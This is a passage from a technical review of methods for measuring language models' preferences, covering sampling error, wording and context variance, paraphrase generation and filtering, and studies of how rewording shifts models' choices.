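A *Wilson interval* gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed share, and it works better than the textbook formula for small samples and shares near 0 or 1. The 95% interval is about 0.62 to 0.98 for 10 of 11, and about 0.24 to 0.76 for 5 of 10. Both intervals include 0.7, so the two results are compatible with the same true rate. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two shares directly, gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the 41-point gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

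Each answer comes from a different wording or scenario, so these intervals include variation from wording or context as well as from random sampling. Eleven repeats of a single wording would have produced an interval of the same width, but it would have applied only to that wording.

Small samples also produce gaps where none exist. Suppose a model favours a principle 80% of the time in general questions and 80% of the time in scenarios. The difference between a sample of 11 and a sample of 10 has a standard deviation of

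$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{11} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10}} \approx 0.175$$

The average absolute difference is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 0.14. With 5.4 scenarios, the average in Gu and colleagues' study, it rises to about 0.17, so even a perfectly consistent model would show an average gap of about 17 points. The gaps they found averaged about 36 points, which chance alone is unlikely to explain. For a single base prompt, however, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 41 points roughly one time in twenty.

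Chance error adds less to a large gap than to a small one, so subtracting 17 from 36 would give too low an estimate of the true gap, 19 points. When the true gap is zero, an error in either direction makes it look larger, but when the true gap is large, errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. With the same amount of noise, a true gap of 30 points would be measured as 31 points on average. The noise floor also changes with the true rate, and is about 21 points instead of 17 for a model that is evenly split.

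These figures hold only if the wordings and scenarios are independent draws from a larger population, which is rarely true. Gu and colleagues wrote their scenarios as variants that share most of their text, so a second variant may add little information to the first. If six scenarios consisted of three pairs that always produced identical answers, they would count as only three, and the noise floor would rise from 17 to about 21 points.

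Paraphrases have the same problem when they come from one source. Blumer and colleagues generated their fifty wordings from a single sentence by asking a language model for ten paraphrases at a time and showing it the earlier ones so that it would avoid duplicates. These wordings are more varied than fifty separate requests might have produced, but they are not a random sample of the ways people ask for a preference. A small sample can also miss a rare wording that has a large effect. A random ten of the fifty would have missed "which one would you put first?" 80% of the time, and the spread among those ten would not have shown that such a wording existed.

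### How much error the usual calculation misses

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied generalizability theory to studies in which language models answer test questions or grade text. These studies measure accuracy and ratings rather than preferences, but the structure of the error is similar. Messing fits a *mixed model*, a statistical model that treats some sources of variation as random samples and others as fixed choices. In simplified form, each score is

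$$Y = \mu + \text{item} + \text{wording} + \text{temperature} + \text{model} + \text{interactions} + \text{noise}$$

An item is a test question or a text to grade, and it plays roughly the same role as a context in a preference study. Messing treats items and wordings as random because researchers want conclusions that hold for others of the same kind. Messing treats temperature and the choice of model as fixed because researchers usually pick them deliberately. The interactions account for cases such as a wording that makes one judge stricter and another more lenient.

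In two applications, one about safety and one about political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that included all the sources, so a conventional analysis would have understated the uncertainty by a factor of about two to three. Messing also simulated studies of different sizes using 4,676 comparisons between chatbot answers. With 100 comparisons, the usual 95% intervals, based on one judge and one wording, contained the average over all the judges and wordings reasonably often. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time because, as in the invented example, more data narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to the right value.

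In the safety application, three judges assessed whether 141 answers to potentially hazardous requests were safe. Compared with a baseline of one judge, one wording and no repeats, using three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the baseline cost, since most of the extra money would go on repeats.

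Three wordings can't be expected to produce the same reduction in a preference study, because most of the reduction came from averaging over judges. Differences among the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. When the model picks an option directly, there are no judges to average over.

Even in this application, the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4% of the variance, which means that rewording the instructions shifted individual judges' judgments in different directions. Similarly, when a study compares the preferences of several models, the wording may have almost no effect on the average across models but still change which model appears to like an option most.

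In a second application, models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Wording and its interactions accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score, and differences among the questions accounted for about 80%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Messing left out a fifth wording, which did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so many replies ran long and were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. One faulty prompt can dominate an estimate of wording variance, so a researcher needs to know whether the paraphrases are interchangeable before using the formula.

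These percentages also depend on the number of questions. Adding questions reduces the variance that comes from them, so wording accounts for a larger share of the total even though its effect on the score is unchanged. A 2.7% share in a study with 200 questions therefore doesn't justify ignoring wording in a study with 5,000.

### Where results settle

Another way to decide how much data is enough is to collect a large sample, draw smaller samples from it, and see how large they must be to give the same result. Several researchers have done this with repeats of a fixed prompt, and the results usually stabilize at small sample sizes.

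Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured refusals. Llama 3.1 8B answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, at four temperatures, and a judge classified each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. A single reply matched the most common classification among the 20 for 92.5% of the requests. The majority of three replies matched it for 95.1%, and the majority of ten for 97.8%. Temperature made a large difference. One reply was enough for 98.7% agreement at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it gave only 90.3%. (The fixed-temperature figures use five replies as the standard of comparison instead of 20.)

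Larger models may need fewer samples on some tasks. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked models where passengers from various American airports would want to travel, which measures the models' predictions of other people's preferences rather than the models' own preferences. The destination lists from a 70-billion-parameter model stabilized after three to six samples, while those from an 8-billion-parameter model took 17.

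Stability across repeated runs is weak evidence of stability across wordings. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rank 140 moral statements by priority, ten times at each temperature setting, and compared the structure of these rankings with that of rankings by 35 people. Their measures of similarity were fairly stable with three runs, and five runs improved them only slightly. But when they paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, the average rankings from the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

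Some of that disagreement is random variation between runs, because each wording had only three runs. Two runs of GPT-5.1 with the same prompt had a correlation of about 0.48. If the wording made no difference, two averages of three runs each should have a correlation of about 0.74, by a standard formula for the reliability of averages. The observed values are far lower, so most of the disagreement probably comes from the wording. A researcher who had checked only the number of repeats would have stopped at three runs and reported a ranking that a paraphrase could largely change.

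Studies that add paraphrases instead of repeats give less reassuring results, but these are easy to misread. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of 34 models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, using the original wording of each question and up to five paraphrases. With each added paraphrase, models gave a single consistent answer to a smaller share of the questions. With all six wordings, the share was around 70–85% on average. This share could not have risen, because a question that has already received two different answers can never become consistent again. The steady decline therefore does not by itself show that paraphrasing increasingly confuses the models, as Lunardi and colleagues suggest. An average over wordings settles as more are added, but the share of consistently answered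 questions keeps falling for as long as any wording can still produce a new answer.

The number of paraphrases needed also depends on the number of answer options. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave LLM judges five wordings of the same grading instructions. On scales with five or ten points, more than half of the wordings agreed on a grade by the third wording in 38% of cases. In another 21% it took all five, and in 41% no grade had a majority. With only two options, five answers always contain a majority, even if they are random, so a study of forced choices needs to report how large the majority was.

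For preferences, Blumer and colleagues compared how consistent choices were under individual wordings and under all fifty combined. When the items were first names, 10–28% of the choices under an individual wording contradicted the best-fitting ranking, except for one wording that mostly produced alphabetical order. When they used the majority choice across the fifty wordings for each pair, 7% did. Combining the wordings gave a more consistent ranking than almost any single wording, but Blumer and colleagues did not test how many of the fifty were needed.

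Subsampling is also limited because Larsen's small samples are drawn from the full sample, so they have to agree with it as they approach its size. Agreement will reach 100% even if the wording of the request caused the same error in all 20 replies. A curve that levels off shows that more data of the same kind would change little, but it doesn't show the effect of a source of variation that the full sample left out.

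### Running a pilot first

The right design depends on variances that differ between tasks, so Messing recommends running a small pilot study that varies every factor likely to matter, then using its estimates to decide how to spend the rest of the budget. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) proposes the same sequence for studies of which brands language models recommend, where the choice is between asking each model more often and asking more models.

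In the MMLU application, Messing tested how much a pilot helps. The calculation from a 30-question pilot led to a plan of adding new questions until none were left and only then adding wordings. At larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of using one wording throughout. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the pilot-based plan. In a separate check, a small pilot led to the same general recommendations as a full study eight times its size.

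For a preference study, the pilot could combine eight wordings with eight contexts and ask each of the 64 prompts three times, for a total of 192 answers. The pilot needs repeats because with one answer per prompt the researcher cannot separate the interaction from the repeat noise. In the main study, a new combination of wording and context is nearly always more useful than a repeat. The researcher should also check that the repeats are genuine. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models stored earlier replies and at first returned them for 99.8% of the repeated requests, so the repeat noise appeared to be zero.

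A pilot with very few wordings gives an imprecise estimate of the wording variance. If wording effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for this variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate with three wordings, and from about half to 3.3 times with ten. The same figures apply to contexts. If wording seems to matter little in a small pilot, keeping several wordings in the main study is still safer than using only one.

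The estimates may not carry over to a different question either, even with the same models and prompts. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 repeats of each. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas the models produced. Several of the prompts used deliberate strategies, such as assigning the model a creative persona, so the 36% does not reflect wording alone. A researcher who studies a model's preferences about both risk and fairness would therefore benefit from including both topics in the pilot and, if the variances differ, choosing the number of wordings and contexts separately for each.

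## Whether paraphrases keep the same meaning

The formula for the error of an average assumes that a study's paraphrases are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the answers, a researcher has no reason to expect one wording to give a different result from another. This assumption is reasonable only if all the wordings have the same meaning. If some of them mean something else, the average does not measure the model's preference under either meaning, and adding more paraphrases does not help.

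Suppose a model picks option A 70% of the time when asked which option it prefers, and 20% of the time when asked which it would take first. If three of ten wordings ask the second question, the average is 55%. A thousand wordings in the same proportions would also give 55%. Mixing the two questions adds $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.5^2$, or about 0.05, to the wording variance, which is five times the value in the earlier 100-answer example. The researcher would conclude that the model is very sensitive to wording, even though it may answer each question consistently.

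Small changes in wording can change a question's meaning. "Which do you prefer?" is about a leaning, but "Which would you select first?" can be about order, and people often do the duller of two tasks first to get it out of the way. "Is it fair?" calls for a moral judgment. In Gu and colleagues' pay question, the base prompt uses "should" and one paraphrase uses "fair". Someone who thinks that pay by contribution and equal pay are both fair could answer yes to the paraphrase and no to the base prompt. The "individual input" in the paraphrase that GPT-4.1 rejected can mean effort or hours rather than results, so the model's "no" may have been a consistent answer to a different question.

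Preference questions have no correct answer, so a researcher has to judge from the wording alone whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. With a factual question, the researcher can also check that both versions have the same correct answer.

### Ways of producing paraphrases

Gu and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand. A writer who knows a question's purpose can avoid many shifts in meaning, but some still occur, as in the pay question, and a few writers will tend to repeat their own phrasing. Writing by hand also takes too long for large studies. Lunardi and colleagues had 53,966 questions to reword, so they used a language model. It refused to paraphrase 31 of them, mostly because of explicit language. That is a tiny share, but refusals could remove the questions of interest from a study of preferences about sensitive topics.

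Free generation, in which the researcher asks a model for paraphrases, is fast but lets the model determine what changes. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) recommends requesting all the paraphrases in one prompt, because a model is likely to vary them less if it writes them one at a time.

Another method expands a seed sentence in several steps. *State of What Art?* (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the original instructions for each task into more than 200 variants on average. One of its methods used separate model calls to describe the task, write an instruction from examples and combine the results. Human checkers judged about 90% of the variants correct for one set of tasks and 84% for another. Small shifts in meaning can add up over several steps. "Prefer" might become "go for", then "pick" and then "pick first", with each change looking harmless. If 90% of rewrites keep the meaning at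 each step, about 73% are still faithful after three.

Controlled transformation, which specifies the kind of change to make, does not guarantee that a paraphrase keeps the same meaning. *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) applied 26 kinds of linguistic change to the instructions for 120 tasks. One of the successful rewrites replaced "Determine how people feel about this text" with an instruction to decide whether the sentiment was positive, negative or neutral. The new version lists the possible answers, which can improve performance but changes the task.

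Some researchers also use "paraphrase" for changes meant to alter a model's choice. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o "paraphrased" moral dilemmas so that each version kept the story but emphasised a different value. By the definitions used here, these versions are contextual prompts, so it would be a mistake to average over them as if they were rewordings.

### AUGMENT

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed AUGMENT, a framework that produces controlled paraphrases and then checks them. It covers five types of change: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, and a rewrite into African American English (AAE). They chose types that linguists had already described and that resemble differences between real users.

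Chataigner and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rewrite the background sentences of questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The model received a rule, one or more examples and a list of restrictions. For prepositions, it had to replace only the prepositions, keep the meaning, make the sentence sound natural and return it unchanged if no replacement worked. It then offered up to five versions in order of preference. Annotators assessed 4,452 of the results. A valid paraphrase had to follow the rule, keep the meaning and sound natural.

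The table gives percentages for each type. The "meaning changed" columns show the share of invalid paraphrases multiplied by the share of those that failed on meaning.

| Type | Valid, GPT-4o | Valid, DeepSeek | Meaning changed, GPT-4o | Meaning changed, DeepSeek | Valid among those the filter kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 82 | 65 | 2 | 2 | 89 |
| Synonyms | 77 | 62 | 9 | 20 | 67 |
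| Voice | 33 | 39 | 21 | 11 | 43 |
| Formal style | 92 | 89 | 2 | 4 | 93 |
| AAE | 72 | 76 | 0 | 1 | 83 |

Paraphrases that fail to keep the meaning are often obvious to a reader. When DeepSeek substituted synonyms, it changed a family that "needed a new roommate" into one that "needed a novel lodger", and described the interested friends as "fascinated". When GPT-4o tried to change the voice, it sometimes left out part of the text.

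Because annotation is expensive, AUGMENT also has an automatic filter with a test for each requirement. Grammar software or a classifier checks whether the model made the right kind of change. For meaning, the filter compares the *embeddings* of the original and new sentences, which are lists of numbers that represent their content, and requires a similarity above 0.75. For naturalness, it checks that a language model's predictions of the words are not much worse for the new sentence than for the original.

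The last column of the table shows that the filter helps with prepositions, but it seems to do almost nothing for synonyms. About 70% of the synonym paraphrases were valid before filtering, and 67% of those it kept were valid, though the two figures probably come from slightly different sets of annotations. More than half of the voice changes that passed the filter were invalid.

Chataigner and colleagues then tested nine open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on BBQ and MMLU. For each sentence they used the first paraphrase that passed the filter, or the original if none did. As a baseline, they asked for paraphrases without specifying a type. On average, the two methods gave similar results, and neither changed any model's BBQ accuracy by more than 1.8% of its original value.

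Averaging over the types of paraphrase hid some of their effects. Chataigner and colleagues found that formal wording raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ by 1.9% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%, while the average change over all five types was close to zero. For Gemma 3 12B, changing the voice lowered accuracy by 7.3% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation, while free paraphrases lowered it by 3.5% and raised it by 0.2%, respectively. In one example, two people, one of them in a wheelchair, came into a lawyer's office, and the question was who had been unable to understand the discussion. Gemma correctly answered that it couldn't tell. With the passive wording "the lawyer's office was entered by two people", it chose the man in the wheelchair.

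Chataigner and colleagues' filter classified most of the free paraphrases as synonym substitutions or formal style, and very few as preposition changes. This suggests that a model that isn't told how to paraphrase makes only some of the possible kinds of changes, although the filter's mistakes make the exact proportions unreliable.

The case for controlled types is weaker than these examples suggest. Free paraphrasing detected sensitivity to wording on BBQ, with statistically significant changes in eight of the nine models, compared with two when the controlled types were averaged, though some of the changes were tiny. However, it could not show which kind of rewording was responsible. When the controlled types were tested separately, 16 of the 45 combinations of model and type showed significant changes on BBQ, but only 2 of 45 did on MMLU, about what chance would produce.

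The largest shifts also came from changes of voice, the type with the worst paraphrases, so part of Gemma's 7.3% drop may be due to awkward or incomplete sentences. But keeping the original sentence when no paraphrase passed makes the measured effects smaller. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the published one. Since the BBQ questions stayed the same, the experiment does not test whether questions such as "which do you prefer?" and "which would you choose?" are equivalent.

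### Strict and loose filters

Most filters use similarity scores, with cut-offs that vary between studies. *RMGAP* (2026) keeps paraphrases that score at least 0.70, while *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) requires 0.80. These cut-offs are not directly comparable, because different embedding models give different scores to the same pair of sentences.

Also, a strict similarity filter could easily keep a paraphrase that changes the meaning and reject one that preserves it. In one AUGMENT paraphrase, an engineering candidate "for a software company" became a candidate "from a software company", which changes the meaning. Wahle and colleagues point out that "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you have to do" give the same advice but share no words.

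Raising the cut-off therefore tends to leave near-copies, which make a model look less sensitive to wording than it is. Suppose wording typically shifts a model's choices by 10 percentage points, but a study's ten paraphrases are light edits of one sentence and share 80% of that variance. The results will differ by only about 4.5 points from one paraphrase to another, and the researcher will calculate a standard error of 1.4 points. The actual error from wording is about 9 points, because every paraphrase shares the quirks of the original sentence.

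Trhlik and colleagues found that context mattered much more than wording, but this finding may be affected by how little their rewording test changed. The test collected 63,000 answers to each version but replaced only a few words in each line, as in "You are producing a news article". The result shows that Llama 3.3 70B is fairly stable under small edits. It is weaker evidence about how the model would respond to a question someone else had written from scratch.

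A lower cut-off instead lets in questions with different meanings, and the researcher then mistakes differences between the model's answers to them for prompt sensitivity.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They kept the rest only if one language model classified the two questions as asking for the same information and a second classified each question as logically implying the other. The second test would exclude the fairness paraphrase if the model detected that "fair" does not imply "should". When people checked about 1,250 pairs, they agreed in 92–98% of cases that both questions asked exactly the same thing.

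Even with these checks, the wording affected the answers of 13 models to factual and mathematical questions. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the majority result across the paraphrases, and up to 47% of the sets contained conflicting results. Faghih and colleagues consider their paraphrases a conservative lower bound on the variety of real language. That argument is stronger for the 23% figure than for the 47% figure, because one paraphrase that changes the question is enough to create a conflict but would rarely change the majority. If 5% of paraphrases changed the question and each set had ten, about 40% of the sets would contain at least one such paraphrase.

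### Checking, grouping and sampling the wordings

Human checks are more practical for preference studies than for large benchmarks because preference studies have fewer questions. Volunteers for *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) judged 200 pairs of sentences in an hour or less. At that speed, one person could check all 230 of Gu and colleagues' paraphrases in little more than an hour. The task also included mismatched pairs, to test the volunteers' attention, and pairs that the automatic filter had rejected. Rejected pairs are worth including because researchers otherwise can't tell how many sound paraphrases a filter discards.

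For preference questions, the checkers should see the answer options too, because a rewording can turn "how much do you agree?" into a yes-or-no question. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, a model checked whether the original options still fitted each paraphrase. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the paraphrases, but four questions had fewer than five that passed, so the researchers wrote the missing ones by hand and marked them in the published data.

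People do not always agree on whether a paraphrase keeps the same meaning. One of AUGMENT's annotators accepted "avoided a lot of work" as a paraphrase of "missed a lot of work", and another rejected it. Overall results can still be repeatable. In *ReproHum*, Arvan and Parde (2025) repeated an earlier human evaluation of whether paraphrases preserved meaning, and their results agreed strongly with the original results.

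The people who check whether paraphrases keep the same meaning should not see the models' answers. "Please identify your preferred option among these two numbers" would pass any reasonable check of meaning, although it gave unusual results in Blumer and colleagues' experiment. If a researcher removed it because of those results, the remaining wordings would agree more closely only because of the selection. A paraphrase should be removed only for a fault in its wording, such as "put first", which suggests sorting.

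When it is unclear whether different wordings are equivalent, researchers can group similar ones and report each group separately. For example, a study could use several paraphrases built around "prefer", several around "choose first" and several around "fair", and average only within each group. Combining the groups is easier to justify if their results agree, and if they don't, the reader can see which question produced which answer. This approach requires more data, and testing many groups will produce some differences by chance, as the MMLU results illustrate.

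If the claim is about ordinary use, a researcher could also sample wordings from real conversations, so that common phrasings count more than rare ones. Suppose a model picks A 80% of the time under casual wording and 50% under formal wording. The unweighted average is 65%, but if nine in ten users write casually, the weighted average is 77%. Chataigner and colleagues note that privacy restrictions make such data hard to obtain, so AUGMENT approximates users' wording with paraphrase types from the linguistic literature, but it does not estimate how often people use each type.

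Wordings taken from real users cannot be assumed to be interchangeable either. The dialect or register of a message is also evidence about the person who wrote it. If the model recommends a different film when the dialect changes, that may be an error or a reasonable guess about the user's taste. People also seldom ask a chatbot which of two tasks it would rather do. In ordinary use, most of its choices come up while it is doing something else, so a realistic sample for a preference study would consist largely of contextual prompts.

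## Experiments that change only the wording

The most direct way to measure the effect of wording is to keep the options the same, reword the question and compare the answers. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, did this with 28 models, using a survey called MoralChoice in which every scenario offers two actions. In 687 scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian instead of running them over. In the other 680, neither action is clearly better, such as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life.

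The models received each scenario in six forms, made from three templates with the actions in both orders. One template required the letter A or B, another required the model to repeat its chosen action word for word, and the third required a yes or no answer to whether it preferred one action to the other.

### Undecided or inconsistent

Scherrer and colleagues summarise a model's answers with the *marginal action likelihood*, the probability that it chooses an action, averaged over the question forms:

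$$p(a) = \sum_{z} p(z)\,p(a \mid z)$$

Here $p(a \mid z)$ is the probability that the model picks action $a$ when the question has form $z$, and $p(z)$ is the weight the researcher gives to that form.

An average of 0.5 can mean that the model is undecided or that its choice depends on the form of the question. Scherrer and colleagues use two more measures to tell these apart. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a choice. With two options it is 0 if the model always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. The *average entropy* is the mean of this figure over the forms. *Question-form consistency* compares the probabilities under each form, $p_z$, with their average, $\bar{p}$, using the KL divergence with base-2 logarithms:

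$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z} D_{\text{KL}}(p_z \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

where $|Z|$ is the number of forms. Two invented models show the difference.

| | Probability of action 1 in each form | Marginal likelihood | Average entropy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided model | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-contradicting model | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

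Many cases fall in between. A model that picks action 1 with probability 0.8 under three forms and 0.2 under the other three also has a marginal likelihood of 0.5, but it scores 0.72 on both other measures.

Both patterns occurred in the survey. Six of the smallest models were unusually uncertain overall about the scenarios with a clear answer. Three of them, from OpenAI, were confident under each form but contradicted themselves between forms. The other three, from Google and the research group BigScience, were unsure under every form. Small samples make the two patterns slightly harder to tell apart. With the ten answers per form that Scherrer and colleagues collected for ambiguous scenarios, a perfectly undecided model would have an average consistency of about 0.94 instead of 1, because its answers would differ slightly between forms by chance.

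An inconsistent model's marginal likelihood also depends on the weights. Ideally $p(z)$ would reflect how people ask such questions, but Scherrer and colleagues point out that this is hard to establish, so the researcher has to choose the weights, and different choices can lead to different conclusions. They gave all six forms equal weight. If someone instead gave 90% of the weight to the three forms that favour action 1, the self-contradicting model's marginal likelihood would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, while the undecided model's would stay at 0.5 under any weights.

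The templates in MoralChoice change both the wording and how the model has to answer. One also changes the question, from what the model would do to what it prefers. The results are therefore weak evidence about how ordinary synonyms affect a model's answers.

### Fifty ways to ask for a favourite

Blumer and colleagues came closer to changing only the wording. They derived fifty wordings from the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The items were 200 numbers, 200 of the most common American first names and 199 fictional city names. For each type, they arranged the items in a random circle and paired each one with its two neighbours, which gave about 200 pairs. They asked about each pair in both orders with all fifty wordings, or about 20,000 comparisons per model for each type. They tested five models on numbers and first names, and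 four of those on city names as well.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each kind of option won, averaged over the fifty wordings.

| Option | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 70 | 78 | 79 | 76 | 72 |
| Name more common among babies born in 2020 | 72 | 75 | 65 | 67 | 75 |
| Name more common among babies born in 1960 | 40 | 34 | 42 | 34 | 37 |
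| Name starting with a vowel | 76 | 74 | 60 | 74 | 75 |
| Number listed first | 59 | 50 | 63 | 48 | 57 |
| Name listed first | 52 | 51 | 82 | 51 | 57 |

All five models favoured larger numbers and currently popular names. Claude Haiku 4.5 also chose the first-listed name 82% of the time. This probably helps explain why its other preferences among names look weaker, since answers decided by position average out to 50%.

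The preference for larger numbers remains after averaging over the fifty wordings, but it does not hold under every one. Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed it when asked which number it would "put first". Some other wordings may favor the larger number, because it is the natural answer to a question about which number has "a greater intrinsic value" or "would score higher in your estimation". Such wordings are too rare to produce the whole result. If four of the fifty always led to the larger number and the rest had no effect, the average rate of choosing the larger number would be only 54%.

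Some of the smaller preferences could be due to which items happened to be compared. To check, Blumer and colleagues simulated models that follow a random but fixed ranking. The study's title refers to a preference for soft-sounding names, like "bouba", over sharp-sounding ones, like "kiki". The real models chose the softer first name 53–62% of the time, depending on the model, but it also won 58% of the time in one of the three random rankings that the study lists. The real models' preference for larger numbers is much harder to explain by chance, because they chose the larger number 70–79% of the time, compared with 41–55% in the random rankings.

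Preferences among the cities depended least on wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash had generated the city names itself, in themed runs such as Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell. When it later chose between them, it favoured ancient cities, mythological places and towns from the video game *The Sims 4* under essentially every wording. It rejected names based on medieval trades or chess just as consistently.

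### What switches a preference on or off

Blumer and colleagues then calculated the win rates for each wording separately. Each wording had at most 400 answers, so chance alone would make a win rate of 70% vary by about 2 percentage points between wordings. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the win rates varied more than chance would produce for all 21 preferences they plotted.

The effects also carried over from one type of item to another. A wording that led the model to favour the first-listed name tended to make it favour the first-listed city too. With "put first", the model mostly chose names and cities in alphabetical order. The differences are therefore unlikely to come from a few odd pairs.

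The features of a sentence that matter are harder to identify. A language model sorted the fifty wordings into groups, and Blumer and colleagues compared the groups' average results. Wordings with decisive or judgmental verbs, such as "opt for" and "endorse", produced stronger preferences than wordings about feelings or taste, such as "resonates". The decisive and judgmental groups contain 29 of the fifty wordings, so a set with more questions about feelings would probably have shown weaker preferences. This is again the problem of choosing $p(z)$.

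Blumer and colleagues also found that commands, such as "Please indicate which of these two names you lean towards", seemed to favour the first-listed option. However, only three of the fifty wordings are commands, and Blumer and colleagues single out one of them, "Please identify your preferred option", as an unexplained outlier. A proper test would need many more commands.

### Separating wording from noise

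Blumer and colleagues' mixed model treats both the wordings and the pairs as random samples. The table shows the percentage of the variance in win rates that came from each, and the rest is noise.

| Model | Numbers: wording | Numbers: pair | Names: wording | Names: pair | Cities: wording | Cities: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.6 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 16.4 | 1.3 | 27.7 |
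| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.5 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 42.2 | 16.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8.6 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 4.5 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 9.3 | – | – |

In 12 of the 14 combinations of model and item type, the differences between wordings were larger than sampling noise would explain. The two exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash with numbers and Gemini 3 Flash with names.

Blumer and colleagues report that wording affected choices between numbers more than choices between names or cities. This was true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in most of their figures. A typical wording shifted its win rates by about 8 points for numbers and about 5 for names and cities. But wording variance was higher for numbers than for names in only two of the five models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as sensitive to wording with cities as with numbers.

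The table probably understates the total influence of wording. Each model answered each combination of wording, pair and order only once, so any effect of a wording on a few particular pairs counts as noise.

### Opinions in five paraphrases

Opinion questions are closer to what most preference studies ask. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, and allowed only the answers "Yes", "No" or "Neither". A language model wrote the questions and paraphrases, and one of the researchers checked them and corrected about 7% of the paraphrases.

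Their main measure is the *consistency rate*, the share of answers to a question's paraphrases that match the most common answer for that question. It was around 90% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

A rate of 90% is less impressive than it sounds. With five paraphrases, a model that chose between yes and no by tossing a coin would score 69% on average. A model that answered yes 90% of the time, regardless of the question, would score 90%. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

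$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement between the answers to the original questions and to their paraphrases, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For the model that says yes 90% of the time, both are 82%, so its kappa is 0.

| Model | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.665 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.642 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.638 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.312 |
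| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.307 |

Llama and GPT-3.5 agreed with each other 93% of the time, despite their low kappas. One would expect this if both almost always chose the same option, whatever the question. Claude had the highest kappa but agreed with the other models on only 33–48% of prompts. It may often have answered "Neither", as it did when Gu and colleagues asked it general questions.

Some of the inconsistency may be reasonable, because at least one paraphrase changes the question. The base question is whether higher education should be free, while the paraphrase is about access "without financial burden", which generous grants could also provide.

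Kappa also cannot reveal a tendency to agree or disagree if "yes" means the same thing in every paraphrase, as it does in this example. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* shows how large this tendency can be. In one test, four of the 16 models answered yes only 15–20% of the time when asked whether using a tool was wise. They said yes about as rarely when the question was reversed. Taken literally, their answers mean that they would use the tool 15–20% of the time under one wording and 75–90% under the other.

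Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that a model's robustness depends more on how developers train it than on its size. Their data cannot establish that, because they compare only five models and only one model's size is public.

### Questionnaires and scenarios

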